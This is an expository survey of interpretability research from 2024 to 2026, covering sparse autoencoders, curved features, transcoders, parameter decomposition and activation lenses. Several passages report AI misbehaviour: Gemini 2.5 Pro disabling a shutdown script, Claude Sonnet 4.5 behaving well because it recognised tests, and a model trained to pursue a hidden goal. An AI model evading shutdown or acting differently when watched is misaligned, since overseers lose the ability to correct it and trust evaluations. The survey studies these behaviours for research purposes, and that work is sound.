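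Leask and colleagues tested whether real latents were such combinations by training a second sparse autoencoder on the directions of the first. It broke a latent for "Einstein" into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The parts resembled latents from smaller dictionaries. The researchers concluded that training ever larger dictionaries is unlikely to produce a canonical set. They were unsure whether one exists, and advised others to try several sizes and keep whichever suits the task.

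Even sparse autoencoders of the same size, trained on the same data, can learn different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random starting point between training runs. For a dictionary of 131,000 latents trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of the latents appeared in both runs. The older L1 design was more stable than TopK. More data may not solve this problem. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, from October 2026, argues that a dictionary's functional behaviour does not guarantee that its features are reproducible.

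The other 70% of latents may still correspond to real features. If a model has far more features than the dictionary has latents, two runs could each find a different sample of them. Bricken and colleagues had also found closely matching Arabic latents in two separately trained models, so some features are stable. But a researcher who has trained only one dictionary cannot tell which of its latents would appear in another run, and an auditor's failure to find a latent for some behaviour is only weak evidence that the model does not represent it.

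### What the reconstruction leaves out

Every dictionary also leaves part of the activation vector unexplained. OpenAI's dictionary for GPT-4 recovered 98.2% of the loss, but removing the unexplained part still reduced the model's performance to that of one trained with about a tenth of the compute.

Both figures can be true, as an example with round numbers shows. Suppose a model's loss is 2.0, rises to 12.0 when the layer's output is set to zero, and is 2.2 when that output is replaced with the dictionary's reconstruction. The dictionary recovers 9.8 of the 10 points, or 98%. But loss falls very slowly as training compute increases. If reaching 2.0 takes ten times as much compute as reaching 2.2, the missing 2% corresponds to nine tenths of the training compute.

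In *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels and colleagues (2024) studied the error vector, the part of an activation that a sparse autoencoder fails to reconstruct. About half of it could be predicted from the original activation vector with a linear function. The tokens that larger dictionaries reconstructed poorly were mostly the same ones that smaller dictionaries did. The predictable half may contain features that a larger dictionary would capture, which fits what Leask and colleagues saw when they moved latents between dictionaries. The other half seemed to contain fewer such features, and sparse autoencoders trained on it did worse, so a larger dictionary of the same kind may never capture it.

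When researchers add the autoencoder's reconstruction error back during steering, as Templeton and colleagues did, the model still runs partly on numbers that nobody has interpreted.

### Readable latents from random networks

Even latents that people can interpret may reveal little about what a model has learned. Heap and colleagues got similar description scores for latents from trained and randomised language models. As a control, they fed a trained model a new random vector each time a token occurred, so that no token had a consistent representation. Descriptions of the resulting latents scored close to chance. The scoring method can therefore detect an absence of structure, but it could not reliably detect whether structure came from training. The gap between trained and randomised models also narrowed as the models got larger.

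Part of the explanation may be very simple. Suppose the input vectors are already sparse sums of directions, x = Dz, where z is a list of mostly zero values, as may be true of the vectors that stand for words. A layer with random weights W turns x into:

Wx = (WD)z

The output is again a sparse sum with the same z, but along new directions, which a sparse autoencoder can find. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random layers can make data look sparser than it was, but they did not settle which effect matters more. They stress that sparse autoencoders may still capture a great deal that is specific to trained models but does not show up in the average scores.

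*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares such results to a famous neuroscience experiment. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis at the time found regions of its brain that seemed to respond, because it did not correct for the very large number of small regions a scan covers. If 10,000 regions each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm, about ten will look active by chance.

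Méloux and colleagues ran 300 film reviews through a copy of BERT with random weights. Several of the main directions in its activations still correlated with whether a review was positive, and a probe could predict this better than chance. They propose a formal test that compares every finding with the results of the same analysis on randomised copies of the network. When they applied this test to probes, some findings disappeared and others shrank considerably.

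They call this a very low bar. The salmon result needed only a statistical correction, whereas many explanations of a neural network can fit the same measurements equally well. They suggest treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty and explicit alternatives.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomized the dictionary instead of the language model. They first made artificial 100-dimensional activation vectors from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time, and trained dictionaries with one feature per direction. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four designs reconstructed the vectors fairly well, explaining 71% of the variance, but missed most of the true directions. TopK found 43% of them, and the other three designs, including Matryoshka, found only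 7% to 9%, nearly all among the most common.

In a real model nobody knows the true directions, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary dictionaries with deliberately handicapped ones. In one version, the latents' directions stayed fixed at random values and only the encoder learned. In a milder version, the directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. On Gemma 2 2B, the mild version came close to ordinary training on every test:

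- It explained 79% of the variance, against 85% for an ordinary JumpReLU dictionary.
- Its descriptions let a language model pick out the right passages 88% of the time, against 90% for an ordinary BatchTopK dictionary.
- It did at least as well at editing facts, such as making the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that people there speak French.

Directions in the mild version can still learn a good deal. One with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a component of 0.6 along something it has learned, whereas a random direction in a space of 2,304 dimensions would have almost none. Directions fixed entirely at random did clearly worse at reconstruction, explaining 58% of the variance, and at editing, where they scored about 0.6 against 0.73. But they matched ordinary training at detecting a concept, such as the language of a text, with the best single latent.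 With more than 70,000 latents to choose from, some will fit almost any concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests rather than a verdict on sparse autoencoders.

Averaging description scores over latents can also mislead. Smith and colleagues imagine a dictionary in which most latents each respond to one specific pair of tokens, while a small group that no one can interpret fires constantly and does all the reconstruction. This dictionary would have an excellent average score, so they recommend weighting each latent's score by how often it fires.

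### Comparisons with simpler tools

Without a list of true features, researchers can still test whether a dictionary helps with a practical task. In some encouraging cases, they had used latents to remove bias from a classifier and to stop a model from writing regular expressions (search patterns used in code). But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) noted in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that each study covered only one example and that the quality of the comparisons varied.

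They therefore compared probes trained on latents with ordinary probes across more than a hundred classification tasks. They concentrated on difficult conditions where a sparse autoencoder might help, such as few training examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, or test data unlike the training data. In each condition, logistic regression on the raw activations did better on average. Probes on latents did better on some individual tasks, so they also tried adding these probes to a toolkit of ordinary methods, but this brought no consistent improvement.

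Dictionaries could reveal problems in datasets, but simple methods without a dictionary could find similar ones. In a well-known collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or not, one latent was about as accurate as the official labels, which exposed how many of the labels were wrong. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes the success of simpler methods as a pattern. The researchers, who say they had wanted sparse autoencoders to win, were repeatedly fooled at first by promising results, but the advantage disappeared once they found a strong enough baseline.

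AxBench, which Wu and colleagues published in 2025, gave similar results for steering. It tests whether a method can steer Gemma 2 models to write about a given concept while still following instructions, and whether it can detect the concept in text. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best for steering, followed by finetuning. Detection worked best using the difference between average activations with and without the concept. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive at either task.

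These comparisons favour methods that learn from labelled examples of the concept being tested, whereas a sparse autoencoder learns its directions without those labels. That explains why it might do worse on familiar data. It had seemed more promising on unfamiliar data, because a few clean concepts should carry over to new situations better than a probe that can pick up any accidental pattern.

### Detecting harmful intent

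Smith and colleagues tested this prediction on the task of detecting whether a user is asking for something harmful, even when the prompt includes a jailbreak, which is text designed to get around a model's refusals. They trained probes on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, using 4,046 prompts with four kinds of jailbreak. The final test used 3,850 prompts from other sources, with two kinds of jailbreak that were absent from the training prompts. It also included prompts that looked harmful but were not, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

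An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect, with an AUROC above 0.999 on the new prompts. The best single latent could not fit the training data. A probe using about 20 latents fit the training data and did well on new prompts of familiar kinds, but it did noticeably worse on unfamiliar kinds. The team had predicted the opposite. Training the dictionary further on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap.

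The dictionary failed to capture some of the information. A linear probe trained on the reconstructed activations instead of the originals had an AUROC only 0.002 lower on familiar prompts, but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones. A dictionary can therefore appear to preserve almost all the information in ordinary data and still lose what matters in a new situation.

The team was not certain why the latents did worse. "Harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary would need many latents to represent it. The dictionary may have lacked the right latents or learned them in a distorted form, for instance through absorption. It may also have had equally clean latents for accidental patterns in the data, so a classifier using few latents could still rely on those patterns. The probe's success does show that the model contained the information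 about harmful intent.

Dictionaries did help expose a flaw in the data. In an early version, one of the best detectors was a latent for question marks, which revealed that only the harmless prompts contained questions. The team corrected this before training the final probes, so the dictionary contributed to the linear probe's near-perfect score. The team thought simpler methods could probably have found the problem too.

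Smith and colleagues gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority because so much work by so many people had produced few clear successes. They said that one disappointing result would not have changed their plans. They suggested that the field had invested too much in this research, though they kept sparse autoencoders as one tool among several.

### Searching for unknown concepts

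In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue that sparse autoencoders are especially good at discovering unknown concepts, though they accept that the method may be worse at acting on known ones. A probe, by contrast, can find harmful intent only if someone thought to look for it. On this view, the negative and positive results do not conflict, because most of the negative ones come from tasks that name the concept in advance. Peng and colleagues see uses in auditing AI systems and in the social and health sciences, where a researcher may have a large body of text and no hypothesis about it.

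There is some evidence for this. DeepMind's researchers used latents to discover that models represent whether they can recall facts about a particular person or thing. In a study by Marks and colleagues, one team trained a model to pursue a hidden goal, and other researchers who did not know the goal found it using sparse autoencoders and other tools. DeepMind's team admired that work but noted that the investigators had access to training data containing some obviously suspicious documents, so part of their success may have amounted to a sophisticated text search.

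The defence is persuasive about what the benchmarks measured, but using sparse autoencoders for discovery has its own problems. Kantamneni and colleagues also tested them on finding unexpected patterns in data, and simple methods matched them. Mistakes are also harder to notice during discovery. Someone who has just found a "deception" latent has only its name and its examples, and would need labelled examples of deception to see which ones it misses. A latent is therefore better as a source of hypotheses than as evidence, and whoever finds one still has to build a dataset to test it.

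### Google DeepMind's turn to "pragmatic interpretability"

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in early December 2025, the Google DeepMind team that had built Gemma Scope announced a broader change. It had stopped trying to completely reverse-engineer neural networks and turned to problems that bear directly on the safety of advanced AI. It gave three reasons. Models had become capable enough to show behaviours that researchers could previously only speculate about. Progress towards full understanding had been disappointing, in the team's own work and elsewhere. Most existing techniques also struggled with the behaviours that now mattered, which involve large models acting in complex environments after long chains of written reasoning.

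Sparse autoencoders were the main example of what had gone wrong. The team had spent much of 2024 on them and had measured progress by the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction error. In hindsight, the team could not tell how much a lower error mattered, since nobody knew how low it had to be for any particular purpose. The team had learned far more from a few practical tests, including the one on harmful intent. Its new policy was to choose a goal that matters, find a "proxy task" that gives measurable feedback on progress towards it, and try the simplest methods first.

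The DeepMind team's main example was Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. The rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had fallen to zero, but the model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well when it did. When researchers subtracted a direction for this awareness from its activations, the rate rose to about 8%. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, stressed that simple steering had worked better here than more complex methods. Sparse autoencoders had not beaten it, although researchers had hoped they would supply cleaner directions for concepts like this one. The DeepMind team thought it possible but unlikely that the subtracted direction had contained something that made the model behave worse.

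Sometimes the simplest method did not involve the model's internals. DeepMind's researchers investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down before it finished a set of math problems. They read its written reasoning, which suggested that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they made clear in the prompt that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied, and they ended the investigation.

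Critics thought the policy would crowd out basic science. One reader of the announcement objected that the most important discoveries often come from curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their work would be used. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* similarly argues that interpretability methods take more resources than testing a model's behaviour, and that if researchers judge both by the same practical score, the work that survives will be whatever scores well, even if it explains nothing.

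The DeepMind team agreed that some researchers should pursue basic science, but said its members disagreed about how many. It also replied that a proxy task can measure understanding, as when researchers use a hypothesis about a model to predict which change to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour. Its position on sparse autoencoders had become close to that of Peng and colleagues. It still considered the autoencoders powerful for exploring a model without a particular question in mind, but advised researchers who know what they are looking for to collect examples and use a simpler method.

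## 2024 to 2026: curved features, decomposed weights and networks trained to be sparse

A sparse autoencoder treats every feature as one direction, which fits some concepts badly. The days of the week, for example, form a cycle, so placing them along a line separates a pair of neighbouring days. From 2024, several groups looked for features that need more than one dimension. Others studied the computation that produces the activations, either by decomposing it or by training new models in which it would be easier to follow.

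### Days of the week on a circle

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) distinguish a two-dimensional feature from a pair of one-dimensional features, which also span a plane. They call a feature reducible if some rotation splits it into parts that are statistically independent or that never occur together. For example, the latitude and longitude of a place might be independent, and two breeds of dog never describe the same dog. A circle cannot be split in either way. If one coordinate of a point on a circle of radius 1 is 0.6, the other must be 0.8 or −0.8, so the coordinates are not independent. They also occur together, since both are nonzero at almost every point.

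To search for such features, they grouped the latents of a sparse autoencoder for GPT-2 by the similarity of their directions. They then reconstructed the activations from one group at a time and looked at the shape of the result. Three of the 1,000 groups formed rings, one with the days of the week in order, one with the months and one with the years of the twentieth century. They found few other interpretable shapes and did not know why.

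A ring might play no part in the model's answers. GPT-2 has a ring of weekdays but gave the right answer to only 8 of 49 questions such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 and Llama 3 8B answered 29, so Engels and colleagues intervened on those two models:

1. Record the activation vectors on the weekday's token for all 49 prompts, and keep the five directions along which they vary most.
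2. Within these, train a linear probe that places day number d on a circle, at (cos(2πd/7), sin(2πd/7)).
3. Pick another day, say Thursday instead of Monday, and move the activation vector to Thursday's point on the circle.
4. Set everything outside the plane of the circle to its average over all prompts, which removes any other trace of Monday.
5. Measure how far the model's preference shifts from "Wednesday", the original answer, to "Saturday".

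In early layers, this worked almost as well as copying the whole layer's activations from a prompt about Thursday. When the researchers moved the activation to other points inside and outside the circle, the answer depended mainly on the angle. The plane from the sparse autoencoder at layer 8 of Mistral worked nearly as well as the probe's. It also worked at layer 6, where the probe from layer 8 failed, so the plane was fairly robust even though no single latent represented it.

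Engels (2025), in *Towards More Interpretable AI With Sparse Autoencoders*, describes this as refuting the hypothesis that every feature is one-dimensional. A weaker form of the hypothesis still holds, because the circle lies in a plane whose contribution adds to those of other features.

### What the circle does and does not do

The intervention shows that the models read the starting day from the circle, but not that they add two days by moving two steps around it. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that when Llama 3.1 8B is asked which month is six months after August, it instead computes 6 + 8 = 14 with the same mechanism it uses for ordinary sums. Later layers then convert 14 to February.

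The best evidence comes from copying part of the activations from a question about months into an unrelated addition prompt. The model then gave the predicted sum, such as 14, in over 60% of cases (counting some answers exactly 100 too high), and it never answered with a month. For questions it had originally got wrong, like "twenty months after October", the copied activations produced the right sum in 63% of interventions, so the model had often done the sum correctly.

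In layer 18, 28 neurons, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP, do most of the adding. Zeroing them cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while zeroing all the layer's other MLP neurons cut it only to 86%. At the token where the addition happens, Feucht and colleagues could not reliably find a circle of months or weekdays until several layers later. They studied only one model and did not work out how the model converts 14 into February. But their results show that the shape of a feature can suggest the wrong algorithm, even when interventions confirm that the model uses the feature.

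It is also doubtful whether the circle represents times between the days. Engels and colleagues had noticed that "very early on Tuesday" moves the activation slightly towards Monday, as if the circle represented time continuously. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced these shifts in Llama 3.1 8B. Clock times shifted the activation by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart, and phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", shifted it by about as much.

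They then used prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted time by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large move in a direction off the circle changed it by one to two hours. When prompts expressed doubt between two days, their activations mostly stayed in line with one of the two days but moved closer to the centre of the circle.

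Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states for the weekdays, which happen to lie in a circle. One would most expect separate states for a concept like this, which has only seven values. Their result gives researchers reason to be cautious about drawing smooth curves through a few points, but it leaves open whether features for continuous quantities behave the same way.

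### A curve for counting characters

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies a quantity with many more values, the number of characters in a line of text. Much of the text that language models train on has lines of fixed width. To predict where a line breaks, a model has to track how many characters the line contains, work out the width from earlier lines, and check whether the next word fits. The Anthropic researchers rewrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, and by the third line Claude 3.5 Haiku predicted the breaks well at every width.

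When the researchers averaged the model's activations for each count of characters so far, from 1 to 150, the averages traced a twisting curve that needed six dimensions to capture 95% of its variation. A linear probe could still predict the count almost perfectly, explaining 98.5% of its variance, so the probe's accuracy alone did not show that the model stores the count along one direction.

If 150 counts lay along a straight line, either the largest activations would be very large or neighbouring counts would be too close to tell apart. On a curve that bends through several dimensions, all the vectors can have similar lengths while neighbours stay distinct.

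Certain attention heads also rotate the curve for the current count so that it lines up, with a small offset, with the curve for the line width. Attention compares two positions in the text by a dot product, which is then largest when the count is just short of the width. If each quantity were a single number, the head could only multiply them, and the product would keep growing instead of peaking where they match. A single head would respond similarly to 5 and 17 remaining characters, so the model combines several heads with different offsets.

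To test this account, Gurnee and colleagues used a line of 42 characters on which the next word, "aluminum", did not fit. They replaced the six-dimensional part of the activations with its average for other character counts, which changed whether the model broke the line. Ablating the same six dimensions had a large effect only where the next token was a line break. Late in the model, the number of characters left and the length of the next word are represented in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate "break" from "don't break". On real text, such a boundary reached an AUROC of 0.91.

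The researchers first noticed the mechanism through ten latents. One fired when the line had roughly 35 to 55 characters, another at 45 to 65, and so on along the curve. Gurnee and colleagues regard the ten latents and the curve as two valid descriptions of the same thing, but the latents break a simple operation such as a rotation into many small interactions, which they call a "complexity tax". The researchers spent a lot of time avoiding it, and could do so because they knew which quantity to plot. Someone reading the latents one by one could easily miss the curve. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* repeated the experiment on open models and reports that automatic descriptions of latents often missed their role in counting.

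### How a sparse autoencoder cuts up a circle

The weekday circle is simple enough to show why a dictionary breaks up curved features. As Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) note in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, a ReLU latent is active on one side of a flat boundary. A straight cut through a circle leaves an arc on that side, so each latent covers one arc. Take a circle of radius 1, and let latent i have its direction at angle θᵢ and the activation:

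fᵢ = ReLU(10 cos(θ − θᵢ) − 9)

This is 1 when the activation vector points exactly at θᵢ and 0 once it is more than about 26° away. Seven such latents, one for each day of the week, reconstruct every day perfectly.

Training favours seven latents, one for each day, because this gives the lowest L1 penalty of the two arrangements compared here. The alternative is to cover the plane with perpendicular axes, which takes four latents, pointing right, left, up and down, because latent activations cannot be negative. Most days then activate two of them at once, and the penalty averages 1.27λ per day. With a latent for each day, only one is active at a time and the penalty is λ.

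A quantity that varies continuously doesn't divide naturally into a fixed number of pieces. Suppose n latents have directions evenly spaced around a circle and only one may be active at a time. A point on the circle midway between two neighbouring directions then loses sin²(180°/n) of its squared length in reconstruction. That is 19% for 7 latents, 2.4% for 20 and 0.1% for 100, so a larger dictionary can always reduce the error by dividing the circle more finely. This is one way the feature splitting that Bricken and colleagues saw can arise.

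In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) looked for the same effect in Llama 3.1 8B, using five designs of sparse autoencoder. (A manifold is a smooth curve or surface.) Ideally, a small fixed group of latents would represent a whole curve, one for each dimension the curve needs. No design came close to this, and each spread a curve over many latents that covered overlapping stretches of it. On the curve for calendar years, some latents fired on years ending in a particular digit, and others indicated the decade.

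Curved features could explain some earlier negative results with autoencoders. Two training runs may divide the same curve at different places, so their latents would differ even though both reconstruct it well. Steering with one latent moves the activation in a straight line, which soon leaves the curve. Bhalla and colleagues argue that many negative findings reflect this mismatch between straight directions and curved features more than a failure of the autoencoders themselves. The argument applies only to curved concepts, so it does not explain problems such as absorption, where a latent for "starts with S" misses the word "short".

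Latents that represent different parts of the same curve are hard to regroup. Engels and colleagues had grouped latents with similar directions, but latents for distant parts of a curve can point in very different directions. Bhalla and colleagues got clearer groups by measuring which latents tend to fire together and which exclude each other, after adjusting for how often each one fires. They recovered known groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and found a group nobody had looked for that represents how uncertain a scientific measurement is. They still consider such regrouping unreliable and call it a workaround.

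### Small groups in place of single latents

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, changed the dictionary itself. Their block-sparse featurizers learn groups of directions, called blocks, and choose whole blocks instead of single latents. In the simplest version, the encoder turns an activation vector x into a list z, divided into G short lists z₁ to z_G. It keeps the k lists with the greatest length |z_g|, sets the rest to zero, and rebuilds the vector:

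x̂ = D₁z₁ + D₂z₂ + … + D_G z_G

Training minimises |x − x̂|². Each D_g holds the directions of one block, and the numbers in z_g can be negative, so two directions are enough to represent a circle. A weekday block could represent Monday as (1, 0) and Tuesday as (0.62, 0.78). The length of z_g measures how strongly the concept is present, and its position within the block distinguishes the variants. One alternative makes the directions in each block perpendicular, and another replaces the fixed number of blocks with a penalty on the lengths of the z_g.

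On artificial data made from known curves and surfaces, single blocks recovered 93% to 97% of the variance of the shape they matched, compared with 53% for an ordinary TopK autoencoder. For real activations, Fel and colleagues compared how many bits it takes to describe a vector to a given accuracy. Blocks need fewer bits to specify what is active. Specifying 10 active blocks out of 1,000 takes about 78 bits. If each block has three directions, splitting the blocks into single latents gives 3,000 entries, and specifying 30 active ones takes about 239 bits. On DINOv3, an image model, descriptions were shortest with blocks of two to four dimensions. Blocks allowed up to 16 dimensions used only about three on average.

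In InceptionV1, each curve-detector neuron responds to curves of one orientation, but a single block stayed active for every orientation, and the position inside the block encoded the orientation. For DINOv3, the researchers rendered twelve objects under a moving sun. One block followed the brightness of the light and another followed the amount of shadow, whatever the object was. In the image generator SDXL, changing the position inside a "pretzel" block changed the kind of pretzel in the picture.

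People could name the blocks that Fel and colleagues show, but the axes inside a block are arbitrary, because rotating them changes nothing. In an SDXL block, similar pictures lay close together, but the researchers could not interpret the axes. They tested only image models and suspect that blocks applied directly to language would not fit the structure of its features.

### Transcoders

All these methods describe what a model represents at one point in the network, but not how the model computes the next representation from it. An MLP block lies between the two, and the effect of an earlier latent on a later one depends on what else is in the input.

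A transcoder imitates the MLP block. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but where an autoencoder reproduces its own input, a transcoder takes the block's input h and predicts the block's output:

f = ReLU(Eh + c)

L = |MLP(h) − (Df + b)|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_m)

Its latents are like the neurons of a much wider MLP in which few neurons are active at a time. Each latent reads along a row of E and writes along a column of D, so the direct connection between two latents in different layers is a single number, the dot product of the direction the earlier one writes and the direction the later one reads. If this number is 0.5 and the earlier latent has activation 3, the earlier latent adds 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 directly to the later latent's input. The dot product depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every text.

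Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda tested transcoders in 2024 on language models with up to 1.4 billion weights and found their latents at least as easy for people to interpret as those of sparse autoencoders. In 2025, Anthropic applied a version with 30 million latents to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each latent reads from one layer and can write to all later ones. The researchers used these latents to draw attribution graphs, which show how latents raise or lower one another's activations on a single prompt. Gurnee and colleagues began their study of line breaks with such a graph.

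Anthropic's researchers said that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The graphs take attention patterns as given, without explaining them, and include error terms for whatever the transcoder fails to predict. The transcoder is also trained only to match the MLP's outputs on ordinary text. It may compute them differently from the MLP, and the difference would show up only on unusual inputs. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) similarly warn that circuits built from learned units may partly reflect the chosen abstraction instead of the model's mechanism.

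### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition avoids imitation by working on the model's own weights. The unit is a part of the weights that carries out one piece of the computation. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), in early 2025. It writes the complete list of weights θ as a sum of parts, each as long as θ itself:

θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C

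Many sets of parts would satisfy this, so APD adds two requirements. First, for each input, it uses gradients to estimate how much each part affects the output, keeps only the few most influential parts, and penalises any change in the output when the network runs on those alone. Second, it favours simple parts, whose matrices read from and write to only a few directions.

APD found one part for each feature in the toy model of superposition, where five features share two dimensions and the correct decomposition is known. But it needed careful tuning, and it stores C full-sized copies of the weights, which is impractical for a large network. The original experiments used only toy models.

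Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), which Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey published later in 2025, uses much smaller pieces. It splits each weight matrix W into pieces of the form uvᵀ, which read one direction v and write one direction u. A small extra network estimates an importance gᵢ(x) between 0 and 1 for every piece i on the input x. Training then runs the model with altered weights:

W′ = m₁u₁v₁ᵀ + m₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + m_C u_C v_Cᵀ, with each mᵢ drawn at random between gᵢ(x) and 1

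The loss penalises any difference between W and the unweighted sum of the pieces, any change in the model's output when it runs on W′, and high importances. A piece with importance 1 stays at full strength. A piece with importance 0 can take any strength from zero to full, so the output must not depend on it. This is a stricter test than removing all the unimportant pieces together, because removing two pieces whose effects cancel out would leave the output unchanged even though each piece matters.

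SPD handled somewhat larger networks than APD, but these were still toy models in which the researchers knew what to expect. The tests show that the method can find the right parts, but they don't show that people could name the parts of a real language model. Goodfire, an interpretability company where Bushnaq and Sharkey work, has continued this research with a method called VPD, which became part of the argument about single neurons. In July 2026, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) still treated finding a readable way to divide the weights of ordinary models as an open problem.

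Parameter decomposition accounts for the weights more completely than a dictionary accounts for activations, because the pieces must add up to the model's full weights. Researchers still have to work out what each piece does and how the pieces active on a given input work together.

### Transformers with few connections

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead trained transformers to be interpretable from the start. SoLU had tried to do this by changing how neurons activate. Gao and colleagues limited the number of connections each neuron has, reasoning that this would keep the model from spreading a concept over many neurons.

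After every training step, the method sets all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero. It starts with all weights in use and gradually lowers the number allowed, until only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero in the sparsest models. It also limits activations, but less strictly, allowing one in four to be nonzero. The models were trained on Python code.

To measure readability, the researchers wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that can perform it with everything outside the circuit fixed at its average activation. A circuit's nodes are single neurons, attention channels, or points where a layer reads from or writes to one entry of the residual stream, and its connections are single nonzero weights.

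Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than circuits that performed equally well in an ordinary model that predicted code just as well. Ablating only the few nodes in a circuit severely damaged performance on its task. The circuits were therefore sufficient and necessary for these tasks, which few earlier explanations of language models had shown so directly.

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. In the first MLP layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Much later in the network, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where it determines which mark the model writes. The main components have a total of 41 connections to the rest of the model, so this explanation leaves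 out most of their connections. Only some of the nodes kept the same meaning across all the training data.

Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. The average falls as a list gets longer, so the model should mistake long nested lists for flat ones. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two among 40 give 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 from a single bracket among 10. The model did make this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. A reader of the circuit could thus predict behaviour on inputs that the researchers had not used to find it, which is a harder test of an explanation than naming the circuit's nodes.

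Gao and colleagues picked three tasks because they looked simple, and interpreting the circuit for each by hand took a researcher about a day. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* examined single weights and could explain a substantial fraction of the nonzero ones in sparse models, far more than in an ordinary small language model.

For a given total number of weights, setting more of them to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improves both, but Gao and colleagues had not managed to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They describe such models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and think the models are unlikely to ever match the most capable ones.

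They therefore also tried to use a sparse model to explain an ordinary one. They trained the two side by side, with "bridges" that translate between their activations before every attention and MLP block, and penalised the sparse model whenever swapping in its activations changed the ordinary model's output. The results are preliminary. The bridges are themselves a kind of sparse autoencoder, so an explanation that uses them still depends on how faithfully a learned dictionary translates the activations.

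## 2024 to 2026: putting activations into words

Sparse autoencoders and the methods that followed them return directions, blocks or circuits, which someone still has to interpret. Another approach describes in words the whole activation vector that a model produces at one token. Earlier, Bills and colleagues had used GPT-4 to describe what a single neuron responds to across many passages.

### Reading activations through the model's vocabulary

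A language model turns vectors into words by multiplying the residual stream after the last layer by the unembedding matrix W_U, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The logit lens applies this matrix to the residual stream at an earlier layer, as if the model had stopped there. In *Interpretability*, Minneker (2026) credits the method to a 2020 post by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist. The method needs no training and works fairly well in late layers. In earlier layers it often produces meaningless lists of tokens, because a model can represent the same concept along different directions at different depths.

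In 2026, Anthropic researchers proposed a correction, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It estimates how a change at one layer affects what the model might say, now or later:

1. Run the model on a prompt and choose a layer and a token.
2. Compute the Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives. Its entry in row i and column j gives the change in entry i of the final residual stream per small increase in entry j at the chosen layer. Do this for the chosen token and for every later token.
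3. Average these matrices over tokens and over 1,000 prompts. The result is a single square matrix J for the layer.
4. To read an activation vector h from that layer, list the tokens with the highest scores in softmax(W_U norm(Jh)), where norm is the model's usual rescaling step.

Suppose the residual stream has two entries, and W_U maps the first to "cat" and the second to "dog". An early layer stores "cat" in the second entry, and later layers swap the two entries. For the early activation (0, 3), the logit lens applies W_U directly and gives "dog". The Jacobian lens first applies J, which here swaps the entries, and gives "cat". The logit lens is the special case where J is the identity.

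Averaging Jacobians over prompts isolates the model's general tendency to say a word, which a Jacobian from one prompt would mix with how the word is used in that prompt. The tuned lens, an older method, also fits a linear map for each layer but trains it to match the model's final predictions. The Anthropic researchers found that the tuned lens tended to give the final answer early and miss the intermediate steps.

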